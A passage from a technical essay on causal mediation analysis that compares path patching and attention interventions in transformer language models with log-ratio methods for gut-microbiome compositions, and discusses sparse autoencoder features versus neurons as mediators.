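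Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, using 100,000 passages of web text. For the baseline, they corrupted every path through the two induction heads. The claim about values scored 64.1%, the claim about queries 48.7% and the claim about keys 53.3%. Tested together, the three claims scored 28.2%. The joint test is harder because each separate test leaves the other two inputs of the induction heads intact.

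They then added paths in stages. Several first-layer heads attend to the token at their own position and pass on a transformed copy of it, and including these paths raised the score to 48.6%. Letting the heads match up to three recent tokens, instead of one, raised it to 55.2%. One of the induction heads also tends to repeat earlier words whether or not they continue a sequence, and adding the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%.

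All of these refinements concern the inputs to the same two induction heads. An ordinary patching score for either head would be the same under every refinement, so we could not tell from it that the simple explanation missed most of the behaviour.

A high score doesn't mean that a hypothesis includes every path that matters, because paths can be redundant, just as heads can. For example, if a set of identical components decides the output by majority vote, any hypothesis that includes a majority of them scores 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a test of sufficiency, not completeness.

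### How many paths there are

In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path goes through one of the 12 heads or takes the skip connection, which makes 13 choices. Over 12 layers this gives:

13¹² = 23,298,085,122,481

That is about 23 trillion paths. If the 144 heads ran one after another and each could feed every later one, there would be 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³. The actual number is smaller because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't feed each other.

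The count of 23 trillion paths leaves out the MLPs. A path can go through or around each MLP, which doubles the choices in every layer and raises the total to about 95 quadrillion. The count also leaves out token positions. In one 15-word example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the single route from the previous token head to the induction heads' keys becomes 13 paths when positions are counted separately, one for each token that the earlier head could read.

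At a thousand paths a second, testing all 23 trillion paths for one pair of inputs would take over 700 years. It would also measure each path's effect only with all the other paths clean. How we divide the total effect among the paths depends on the order in which we switch them, and there are (13¹²)! orders. We can compute the effect of any particular path in a few runs, but an exhaustive attribution to paths is impossible even for a small model from 2019.

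There are far fewer edges than paths. A head can feed any head in a later layer, so GPT-2 small has 9,504 direct connections between heads, and we can test them all. But edge effects do not determine path effects. If B passes on to C only what it received from components other than A, the edges from A to B and from B to C may both matter while the path from A through B to C has no effect.

A few paths may account for most of a behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. The score was still 72.8% when they corrupted the paths through all but two heads, and 98.0% when they corrupted the paths through all but eight. Eight heads can form at most 2⁸ = 256 paths, ignoring the MLPs, which the experiment left in place.

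It is hard to find those paths without trying the rest. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of language models trained in different languages, describes the usual approach of working backwards from the output. Researchers find the heads that affect the answer, then the heads that affect those, and so on. This keeps the number of runs manageable because they never examine what feeds a head they have already discarded. But if they discard two late heads because each can replace the other, they may also miss the earlier heads that supply them.

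## Mediators that are shares of a whole

Mediators that are shares of a whole must add up to one, so we can't change one while all the others stay the same, as we could at least imagine doing in the examples so far. Attention weights are shares of this kind, but most of the statistical work on the problem comes from research on gut bacteria.

Researchers identify the bacteria in a stool sample by sequencing fragments of DNA and counting how many belong to each taxon (a group of related organisms, such as a genus). The total count is an arbitrary result of the sequencing technique, so only the proportions are informative. Suppose taxa A, B and C make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the bacteria. If A doubles in number and the others do not change, the shares become about 67%, 27% and 7%, and B and C seem to have declined. Jiang and Li (2026) warn in *Microbiome mediation analysis* that mediation methods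 designed for other biological data can therefore find spurious associations.

The possible compositions form a simplex, which for three shares is a triangle where each corner is a composition made up of a single taxon. Lundborg and Pfister (2023) point out in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* that any change to a composition must specify what happens to every share. If A falls from 50% to 25%, B and C could grow in proportion, from 40% and 10% to 60% and 15%. Alternatively, B alone could grow to 65%, or C alone could grow to 35%. If B and C affect health differently, the same fall in A can have three different effects on health.

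### From shares to log-ratios

In 1982 the statistician John Aitchison proposed analysing compositions using the logarithms of ratios between shares. The ratio of two shares does not depend on the total count, and its logarithm can take any value, so standard methods apply.

The additive log-ratio transformation divides every share by the share of one reference taxon. With C as the reference, the composition of 50%, 40% and 10% becomes:

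ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61

ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39

Two numbers are enough to describe the three shares, because any two of them determine the third. But both ratios contain C, so the two axes are not at right angles, and the distance between two compositions depends on which share is the reference.

*Inverse Probability Weighting-based Mediation Analysis for Microbiome Data* (2021) uses the centred log-ratio transformation, which divides each share by the geometric mean of all the shares and takes the logarithm. This treats the taxa alike and gives 0.611, 0.388 and −0.999. The values always sum to zero, so one is still redundant.

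The isometric log-ratio transformation avoids both problems. We split the taxa into two groups, then split each group again until every taxon is alone. Each split gives one coordinate, called a balance:

M = √(rs/(r + s)) × ln(g₊/g₋)

Here r and s are the numbers of taxa on the two sides of the split, and g₊ and g₋ are the geometric means of their shares. If we first separate A from the other two and then B from C, we get:

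M₁ = √(2/3) × ln(0.5/√(0.4 × 0.1)) = 0.816 × ln 2.5 = 0.748

M₂ = √(1/2) × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.707 × ln 4 = 0.980

The square roots scale the coordinates so that the axes form an orthonormal basis (at right angles, with units of equal length). Every pair of values for M₁ and M₂ corresponds to exactly one composition.

### Indirect effects through balances

Kartiosuo, Nevalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis-driven mediation analysis for compositional data*, use balances as mediators. Their overall indirect effect treats the whole composition as a block:

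overall indirect effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

This is the total indirect effect of the composition, averaged over people. They then divide it by switching the balances one at a time. With two balances, the parts are:

effect through M₁ = Y(a, M₁(a), M₂(a′)) − Y(a, M₁(a′), M₂(a′))

effect through M₂ = Y(a, M₁(a), M₂(a)) − Y(a, M₁(a), M₂(a′))

Like any sequential decomposition, this one sums to the overall effect, but its terms can depend on the order of switching. Kartiosuo and colleagues also consider changing each balance while all the others keep their treated values, as in noising. These effects, like noising scores, need not sum to the overall effect.

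To estimate the effects, they assume two linear models, where X is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it:

Mₖ = bₖ + βₖX + error

Y = c + γ₁M₁ + γ₂M₂ + … + θX + error

The direct effect is then θ, the effect through balance k is βₖγₖ, and the overall indirect effect is the sum of these products. Both definitions of the effect through a balance give the same answer because the second equation has no interactions among the balances or between a balance and the treatment. The products can have opposite signs, so the effect through a single balance can be larger than the overall indirect effect.

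Kartiosuo and colleagues argue that an indirect effect through a single share can't be defined as a counterfactual, because changing one share changes the rest of the composition. An effect through a balance can be defined this way if that balance can be set without moving the others, which they consider plausible because of how successive splits work.

The assumption is mathematically correct, since any combination of balances describes a possible composition, but biology may prevent a gut from reaching some of those compositions. If B feeds on something that A produces, a treatment that changes the amount of A relative to B and C may also change the amount of B relative to C. The model allows the balances to be correlated but not to cause one another.

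Keeping a balance fixed also does not keep a taxon's share fixed. Suppose we hold A's balance, M₁, at 0.748 and lower M₂ from 0.980 to 0, which makes B and C equally common. The shares of A, B and C change from 50%, 40% and 10% to about 56%, 22% and 22%, and A goes from 1.25 times as common as B to 2.5 times.

The contrast between shares and balances is also less sharp than Kartiosuo and colleagues suggest. If we lower M₁ and hold M₂ fixed, A shrinks while B and C grow by the same factor. This is one of the three ways of reducing A described above. An effect through A's share is well defined once we adopt this rule for how the other shares change, and using the balance already imposes the rule. Lundborg and Pfister let researchers choose the rule explicitly. One of their measures sets a share to zero, rescales the others to add up to one, and averages the resulting change in the expected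 outcome over the people whose share was above zero. They describe this measure as purely statistical, with a causal meaning only under further assumptions.

### One overall effect and many ways to divide it

Suppose a treatment changes the shares of A, B and C from 50%, 40% and 10% to 25%, 60% and 15%. M₁ falls by 0.897, from 0.748 to −0.149. M₂ stays at 0.980 because B is still four times as common as C. If the outcome rises by 13.38 for each unit that M₁ falls and does not depend on M₂, the effect through M₁ is 0.897 × 13.38 = 12, and the effect through M₂ is zero.

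The data don't determine which taxon we separate first. We could separate C from A and B, and then A from B. Or we could contrast each taxon with all the others in turn, using a new set of balances each time and keeping only the first balance from each set. Kartiosuo and colleagues call this approach alternating pivots.

| Balances | Effects | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A against B and C, then B against C | 12, 0 | 12 |
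| C against A and B, then A against B | 3, 9 | 12 |
| Alternating pivots for A, B and C | 12, 3, 3 | 18 |

The first two rows have the same sum because one set of balances is a rotation of the other (or a rotation combined with a reflection). If P is the matrix that converts the old balances into the new ones, both lists of coefficients change in the same way, to Pβ and Pγ. The overall effect is their inner product:

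(Pγ)ᵀ(Pβ) = γᵀPᵀPβ = γᵀβ

PᵀP is the identity matrix because P preserves lengths and angles. The individual products βₖγₖ do change, since each depends on the direction of its axis.

This proof covers linear models, but the overall effect doesn't depend on the basis in nonlinear models either. It is defined by comparing the outcome under two whole compositions, and describing them in different coordinates can't change the outcome. How the effect is divided among the balances does depend on the basis. Both sets of balances fit the data equally well in a linear regression, so we can't use the data to decide whether 12 and 0 or 3 and 9 is the right division.

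Kartiosuo and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose the splits in advance from biological knowledge, such as how the taxa are related. They show in a simulation with five taxa that a wrong choice can produce misleading effects. The treatment lowers the first taxon from 60% to 50% and raises each of the others from 10% to 12.5%. The true overall indirect effect is 0.10, and all of it goes through the balance between the first taxon and the rest.

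| Balances | Estimated effects | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First taxon separated first | 0.10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 |
| Last taxon separated first | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Alternating pivots | 0.10, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0 | 0.13 |

With the wrong splits, every balance seems to mediate some of the effect. With alternating pivots, the sum is too large, and Kartiosuo and colleagues conclude that this approach can't be used to estimate the overall effect.

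However, the excess is predictable. With n taxa, the balance between one taxon and the rest equals its centred log-ratio multiplied by √(n/(n − 1)). Its coefficient in a linear outcome model contains the same factor, so the sum over alternating pivots is n/(n − 1) times the overall effect. The factor is 3/2 for three taxa, which turns 12 into 18, and 5/4 for five, which turns 0.10 into 0.125. With 50 taxa, the excess is only about 2%. In an ordinary linear regression, dividing the sum by this factor would give the right total but would not remove the small effects wrongly assigned to the other taxa.

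Their other simulations show that estimates can be imprecise even with the correct splits. In one scenario with 1,000 people and a true overall effect of 0.10, the standard error was 0.036 when people's gut bacteria varied greatly for reasons other than the treatment, but about 1.2 when everyone with the same treatment and background had the same underlying proportions. If the composition hardly varies except with the treatment, the data contain little information about how the composition itself affects the outcome. An experimenter who could set the composition directly would not have this problem.

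### Fibre, insulin and zeros

Kartiosuo and colleagues applied the method to 264 participants in a Finnish study, of whom 63 ate at least 25 grams of fibre a day. They asked whether gut bacteria explain the association between eating enough fibre and having less insulin in the blood. High insulin can be a sign that the body is responding poorly to it.

The first analysis covered 11 genera within one phylum (a much broader group), the Actinobacteria. The total effect of fibre on the logarithm of insulin was −0.106, or about 10% less insulin. The direct effect was −0.095 and the overall indirect effect was −0.011 (90% confidence interval −0.073 to 0.051). The largest effect through a single balance was −0.017, for the genus *Enterorhabdus* against related genera. This is larger than the overall indirect effect because the effects through some other balances had the opposite sign. Its interval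 also includes zero.

In a second analysis, the researchers compared the whole phylum with the ten other phyla in the data. The effect through this balance was −0.019, and the overall indirect effect was −0.006, or about 5% of the total effect. Neither analysis provides good evidence that gut bacteria mediate the effect. The researchers also measured diet, bacteria and insulin at the same visit and adjusted only for sex and for whether participants had received dietary advice in an earlier trial. They present the analysis as a demonstration of the method.

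The *Enterorhabdus* result also shows how much can depend on the treatment of zeros. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Kartiosuo and colleagues replaced every zero count with 0.5. The association between fibre and the *Enterorhabdus* balance was strongest among women who had received the dietary advice. The women in this group who ate little fibre had an average of 0.70 *Enterorhabdus* fragments each, so at least 30% of them must have had none. The balances of the women with none depend on the choice of 0.5. Replacing a zero with 0.05 instead would lower the logarithm of that count by 2.3.

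Jiang and Li list small replacement values of this kind for all six log-ratio methods they compare. They note that a zero may mean either that a taxon is absent or that sequencing missed it. Another method they review, MarZIC, separates the effect of a taxon's presence from the effect of its abundance. Lundborg and Pfister need no replacement values because they define their effects in terms of the shares themselves, which can be zero.

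### Searching for the taxa that mediate

Researchers often have no hypothesis about how to split the taxa and want to find out which ones matter. *A Bayesian Joint Model for Compositional Mediation Effect Selection in Microbiome Data* (Fu, Koslovsky and colleagues, 2023) fits two linked models at once. One describes how the treatment changes the underlying proportions that generate the counts, and the other is a linear regression of the outcome on balances. Fitting them together carries the uncertainty about the proportions into the estimated effects. The prior for each tested coefficient gives some probability to a value of exactly zero, so the analysis also selects taxa.

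The assumptions are that every treatment and every balance value has a positive probability, that the treatment and the bacteria do not interact in their effect on the outcome, and that there is no unmeasured confounding. Randomising the treatment rules out confounders of the treatment, but not common causes of the bacteria and the outcome. The no-interaction assumption simplifies the model but is not needed to define the effects.

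Fu and colleagues also give each taxon its own effect, calculated by multiplying the change in the logarithm of its share by that logarithm's coefficient. In the example with A, B and C, this divides the 12 into 7.6, 2.2 and 2.2. Kartiosuo and colleagues object that these parts do not correspond to any causal contrast. No intervention can change the logarithm of B's share without also changing that of A or C.

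These effects can also depend on the order in which the model separates the taxa. The order would not affect the formula's result if the coefficients were free, but the prior can set the coefficient of a particular balance to zero, and the order determines the balances. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend running the model once for each taxon, with that taxon separated first.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation effect selection in high-dimensional and compositional microbiome data*, also take each taxon in turn as the first to be separated. They test whether the treatment changes the taxon's balance and whether the balance affects the outcome, and keep the larger of the two p-values. To limit the risk of false discoveries, they then use a closed testing procedure, which counts a taxon as a mediator only if it rejects the hypothesis "nothing in this set mediates" for every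 set that contains the taxon. Jiang and Li warn that this may be too conservative when many taxa have weak effects.

Fu and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 200 subjects and 50 taxa, three of which were mediators. With no unmeasured confounding, their recommended strategy found 97% of the mediators and closed testing found 99%. With confounding, these figures fell to 56% and 64%, although neither method produced many false positives. Identifying the mediators was easier than estimating the effects. Even without confounding, the Bayesian estimate of the direct effect had an average bias of 0.66, when the true effect was 1.

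The methods disagreed on real data. Fu and colleagues analysed 36 male mice, 23 of which had received low doses of antibiotics early in life, to see whether gut bacteria mediated the antibiotics' effect on weight. They tried three strategies for selecting taxa with their own model, as well as closed testing.

| Method | Taxa selected |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model, one run for each taxon | *Candidatus* Arthromitus, Clostridiales |
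| Bayesian model, single run | Coriobacteriaceae, S24-7, *Akkermansia* |
| Bayesian model, second run without inactive terms | none |
| Closed testing | *Candidatus* Arthromitus, Coriobacteriaceae |

The first two strategies use the same model and the same mice but select no taxa in common. Zhang and colleagues had themselves applied closed testing to the gut bacteria of antibiotic-treated mice and selected *Coprobacillus* and *Adlercreutzia*. We should expect some instability with 36 animals, and the simulations suggest that the single run is the least reliable strategy. The estimated overall indirect effect was −0.445 standard deviations of weight, but its 95% interval, from −1.129 to 0.171, includes zero, so it is not clear that there was an indirect effect to divide.

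The published code for *High-dimensional mediation analysis for compositional microbiome data*, by Zhang and colleagues, also reports the relative importance of each selected taxon. It divides the absolute value of the taxon's effect by the sum of the absolute values for all the selected taxa. If it selected A, B and C in the example above, their relative importance would be 67%, 17% and 17%. Apart from rounding, these percentages always add up to 100, even if the effects have opposite signs and cancel out completely.

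## Attention weights and activation vectors as compositional mediators

Unlike the proportions of bacteria in a gut, a head's attention weights come from scores that researchers can read. The softmax makes each weight Aᵢ proportional to the exponential of its score sᵢ, so the logarithm of the ratio of two weights is the difference between their scores:

ln(Aᵢ/Aⱼ) = sᵢ − sⱼ

Suppose an attention head gives "Mary" a score of 1.79, "store" a score of 1.10 and "John" a score of 0. The exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The log-ratio of "Mary" to "John" is ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, which is the difference between their scores. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) shows that each centred log-ratio equals the score minus the average score (0.83, 0.14 and −0.96 here). The log-ratio coordinates that statisticians construct for gut bacteria can therefore be calculated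 directly from the scores the model already computes.

The exponential of an attention score corresponds to the actual number of bacteria in a taxon, before sequencing reduces the numbers to proportions. An analysis of ratios alone would miss any effect of the total number of bacteria on health, so it has to assume there is none. For an attention head the same assumption is exactly true, because adding a constant to every score changes the total of the exponentials but none of the weights.

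Zeros are also less of a problem, because a softmax weight is always above zero unless the model masks the token, for example when it comes later in the text. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026), which applies log-ratio methods to attention weights, treats masked tokens as structural zeros. The ratios among the remaining weights do not change, so there is no need to replace a zero with an arbitrary small number.

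The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is also a log-ratio of two output probabilities, and equals √2 times the balance between them. It is one coordinate of a composition with about 50,000 shares. A component that makes both names more likely by the same factor has no effect on this coordinate. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) shows how to turn logits into balances for any tree that groups the outputs, so researchers could also measure the balance between names and other words. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) instead uses Shapley values to explain the whole predicted distribution.

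### Changing one weight

Suppose each token's value vector is a single number, the amount it adds to the logit difference per unit of attention. Let this number be 1 for "Mary", 0 for "store" and −2 for "John". The head's output is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.4. The effect of raising the weight on "Mary" to 0.8 depends on which other weights fall.

| Rule | Mary | store | John | Output | Change |
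|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Others shrink in proportion | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Only "store" shrinks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.2 |

"John" can't supply the extra 0.2 alone because its weight is only 0.1. *What are you sinking?* (2025) calls attention a zero-sum resource for this reason.

We can produce the proportional change by adding 0.98 to the score of "Mary" and leaving the other scores alone. To take the weight only from "store", we have to change two scores, adding 0.29 to "Mary" and subtracting 1.10 from "store". Changing a single score therefore changes all the other weights by the same proportion. We can set scores one at a time, so they are not subject to Kartiosuo and colleagues' objection that no counterfactual can change one share by itself.

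Some researchers already intervene on scores. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), a study of how audio language models remember sounds from earlier in a conversation, adds ln 2, ln 4 or ln 8 to the scores of one turn. This multiplies the ratio of those weights to the others by 2, 4 or 8, but the weights grow by less. Adding ln 2 to the score of "Mary" changes the exponentials to 12, 3 and 1, so its weight rises only from 0.6 to 0.75. *Mask2Cause* (2026), a paper on a method for finding causes in time series, states that, in general, adding the logarithm of a mask to the scores is equivalent to multiplying the weights by the mask and rescaling them to sum to one.

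Patching a single score from another run is less straightforward, because adding a constant to all of that run's scores leaves its weights unchanged but can change the sign of the patch's effect. Suppose that on the corrupted input the weights at the same three positions are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, from scores of 0, 1.10 and 1.79. If we patch the first of these scores into the clean run, the weight on "Mary" falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Adding 2.77 to each corrupted score would give the same corrupted weights, but patching the first score would then raise the weight on "Mary" to 0.8.

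This can happen in GPT-2, which adds a fixed vector to every key. Each score in a row therefore contains the same extra term, whose size depends on the query. We can avoid the problem by patching a balance instead. If we give "Mary" its corrupted balance against the other two tokens and keep the ratio between those two at 3 to 1, the weight on "Mary" becomes 0.09 whatever the constant is. Replacing all of a head's attention weights together, as Vig and colleagues did, also avoids the problem but doesn't divide the effect among the tokens.

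### Masking a token and zeroing its weight

A researcher can stop a head from using "Mary" by masking the token, which sets its score to minus infinity before the softmax, or by zeroing its weight after the softmax. Masking changes the weights to 0, 0.75 and 0.25, and the output falls from 0.4 to −0.5. Zeroing leaves weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to only 0.4, and the output falls to −0.2.

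If the token has weight A and value v, the change in the output is:

zeroing: A × (0 − v) = 0.6 × (0 − 1) = −0.6

masking: A × (m − v) = 0.6 × (−0.5 − 1) = −0.9

Zeroing replaces the value of "Mary" with zero, and masking replaces it with m, the weighted average value of the remaining tokens. Patching in a corrupted value v′ while keeping the weights would change the output by A × (v′ − v). Only the change from patching can be part of a natural effect, because zeroing and masking do not use a value from another input.

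The effect of zeroing also depends on any constant added to the values, and GPT-2 adds a fixed vector to every value. Suppose this adds 1 to each value in the example, making them 2, 1 and −1. The output rises by 1 whatever the weights are, so the constant carries no information about which token the head used. Masking "Mary" still lowers the output by 0.9, but zeroing now lowers it by 1.2 instead of 0.6.

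Masking is common in current work under the name "attention knockout". *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses it alongside activation patching and sets the chosen scores to minus infinity in every head of a group of layers. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, masks single layers, groups of neighbouring layers and all layers. Masking a group is useful because information can bypass a single masked layer through the residual stream.

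The choice between masking and zeroing matters most for attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first in the text) that receive much of a head's attention. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero. Zeroing its weight doesn't change the head's output, but masking it multiplies every other token's contribution by ten.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares masking with zeroing on the first token in a robot control model. Masking changed the output of the attention layers by 5.67 on average, compared with 2.96 for zeroing. These averages leave out about half of the queries in layer 1, where attention to the token is greatest. But from all 15 starting states, masking changed the robot's final action less than zeroing did. The later computation therefore reversed the order of the two effects, so neither measurement can be used in place of the other.

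Some models add a phantom position to each row of attention weights, with a learned score but no value. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the phantom receives 48% of the weight in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and 34% in the others. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than one, but their log-ratios still equal differences between scores. A phantom also makes masking more like zeroing, because it absorbs part of the weight that masking releases. If a phantom took half of the weight in our example, zeroing "Mary" would lower the output by 0.30, and masking "Mary" would lower it by 0.34.

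*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) lists several alternatives to the softmax. In sigmoid attention, for example, each weight depends only on its own score, so the weights need not sum to one, and masking a token has the same effect as setting its weight to zero.

### Activation vectors have no fixed total

The activation of a head or an MLP is a vector whose numbers can be positive, negative or zero, with no fixed sum. We can change one number without changing the others, so we need no rule for adjusting the rest. Log-ratios are not defined for negative numbers or zeros.

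The length of an activation vector can also carry information, whereas doubling every count in a composition leaves it unchanged. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks when added at four different lengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer the model towards their own task but, when added together, steer it towards an unrelated one, so the effect of a sum of activations need not resemble the effects of its terms.

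Normalisation partly restores a constraint on scale. Before the residual stream enters each head or MLP, GPT-2 subtracts the average of the stream's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Apart from a fixed rescaling that the model learns, the squares of the resulting numbers always add up to the same total.

For example, a stream of two numbers, 3 and 4, has length 5. If we skip subtracting the average, dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1. If a patch changes the 4 to 0, the normalised numbers become 1 and 0. The first number rises from 0.6 to 1 although we did not patch it, just as "store" and "John" gain weight when we mask "Mary".

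The constraint applies to each component's normalised input, not to the stream itself. Doubling the stream would leave the next component's input and output unchanged, but the model would add that output to a stream twice as large, so it would have less influence on later components. The length of a single term can still affect the normalised input, because changing it changes the direction of the whole stream. This is how the steering vector's length can matter in Hewitt's experiment.

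Another consequence is that effects do not grow in proportion to the change. If we raise the 3 to 6 and leave the 4 alone, the first normalised number rises by 0.23, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives 0.38. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post, reports that linear estimates of neuron effects in the model Gemma-2-2B become too high for large changes, and attributes this to normalisation and to interactions in later layers.

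### The same effect in two bases

Even when the numbers in a vector have no fixed total, how we divide the vector's effect among them depends on the choice of axes, as it does for balances.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, and the logit difference is x₁ − x₂. The effect through x₁ is +1, and the effect through x₂ is −1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

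u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

w = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

The logit difference is √2 × w, so it doesn't depend on u. Changing the input changes u but not w, so neither coordinate mediates an effect of the input on the logit difference.

| Coordinates | Changes | Sensitivities | Effects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | +1, −1 | 0 |
| u and w | √2, 0 | 0, √2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

As with balances, the joint effect of replacing the whole vector does not depend on the axes. Patching a head replaces its entire output, so the scores for heads in the indirect object circuit are unaffected by this problem. The problem arises when researchers divide a vector into neurons, directions or learned features.

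In the example, x₁ − x₂ is zero on both inputs, but patching x₁ alone makes it 1, a value it has in neither unpatched run. The score of +1 correctly gives the effect of editing only x₁, but it is misleading as an account of how the model responds to the change of input. The model's output depends only on x₁ − x₂, so it is the same for both inputs.

Mueller and colleagues distinguish mediators that follow the neuron axes from those that do not, such as a subspace found by learning a rotation. A learned direction can represent a concept spread across many neurons. But there are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to search for one. A search for large effects could select x₁ even if u and w explained the model better.

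In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) describe a result of this kind by Makelov and colleagues. Patching what seemed to be the right direction produced the expected change in behaviour, but so did activating an orthogonal direction in the same subspace. Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions that justify attributing an effect to a particular direction. None of the ten interpretability papers they chose to illustrate the problem had a section on such assumptions.

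### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of a feature, and b is a constant vector. Training makes most strengths zero on any given input. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept, and they use the strengths as mediators. The sum only approximates h, and the difference between the two is a further mediator.

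*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses coloured shapes to explain why dictionaries can differ. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination. The larger one describes a blue square with one active feature instead of two, so training favours it even though it contains no new information.

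The choice of dictionary can change an attribution. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a shape is blue and 0 otherwise. The clean input shows a blue square and the corrupted input a blue circle, so the total effect is zero. In a small dictionary with separate features for "blue", "square" and "circle", "blue" stays active and the changes in the other two have no effect. In a larger dictionary with features for "blue square" and "blue circle", noising each feature separately gives an effect of −1 for switching off "blue square" and +1 for switching on "blue circle", even though the output depends only on colour, which has not changed.

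Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information that it lacked. The researchers then trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and other concepts. These combinations explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features are at best partly combinations of simpler ones.

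Features can also differ between dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 features. A researcher who trained another dictionary would therefore get a largely different list of mediators for the same activations.

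In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in smaller dictionaries. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable features are active less often.

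The individual directions of the unstable features changed from one dictionary to the next, but together they covered much the same subspace, so the features were not just noise. We would expect this if the dictionaries represented the same information along different axes. For such features, the joint effect of the subspace should be easier to reproduce than the effects of individual features, since it does not depend on the axes.

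### Are neurons a better basis?

An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so each neuron has its own equation in the model's computation, while a rotated combination of neurons does not. The residual stream has no natural axes of this kind because, if we ignore normalisation, we could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing any output.

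This makes neurons less arbitrary mediators than the coordinates of the stream, but it does not remove the cancellation problem. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream, and later layers receive only the sum. If one neuron adds 1 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1, later layers cannot distinguish this from the case where neither neuron is active. The scores of +1 and −1 are still useful to a researcher who plans to disable one of the neurons.

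Many researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. Recent work suggests that these researchers overestimated the problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

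*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. What a neuron adds is more relevant to mediation than what activates it, because an indirect effect depends on what a component does to the output.

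The companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as directions trained for the purpose. Neurons are therefore useful units for intervention, and training another dictionary does not change them. But other neurons can cancel or duplicate a neuron's effect, even when its meaning is clear. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so each neuron's score may be small even when the joint effect is large.

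It is also unclear whether neurons are few enough to analyse. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a small number of its MLPs, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They did not remove any activations from a shared expert that processes every token. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, about 18% of the model's active neurons remain if the shared expert's neurons are counted too.

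inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a single clear meaning, there would be about 41 billion pairs whose interactions a researcher might need to measure.

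## The assumption of no unmeasured confounding

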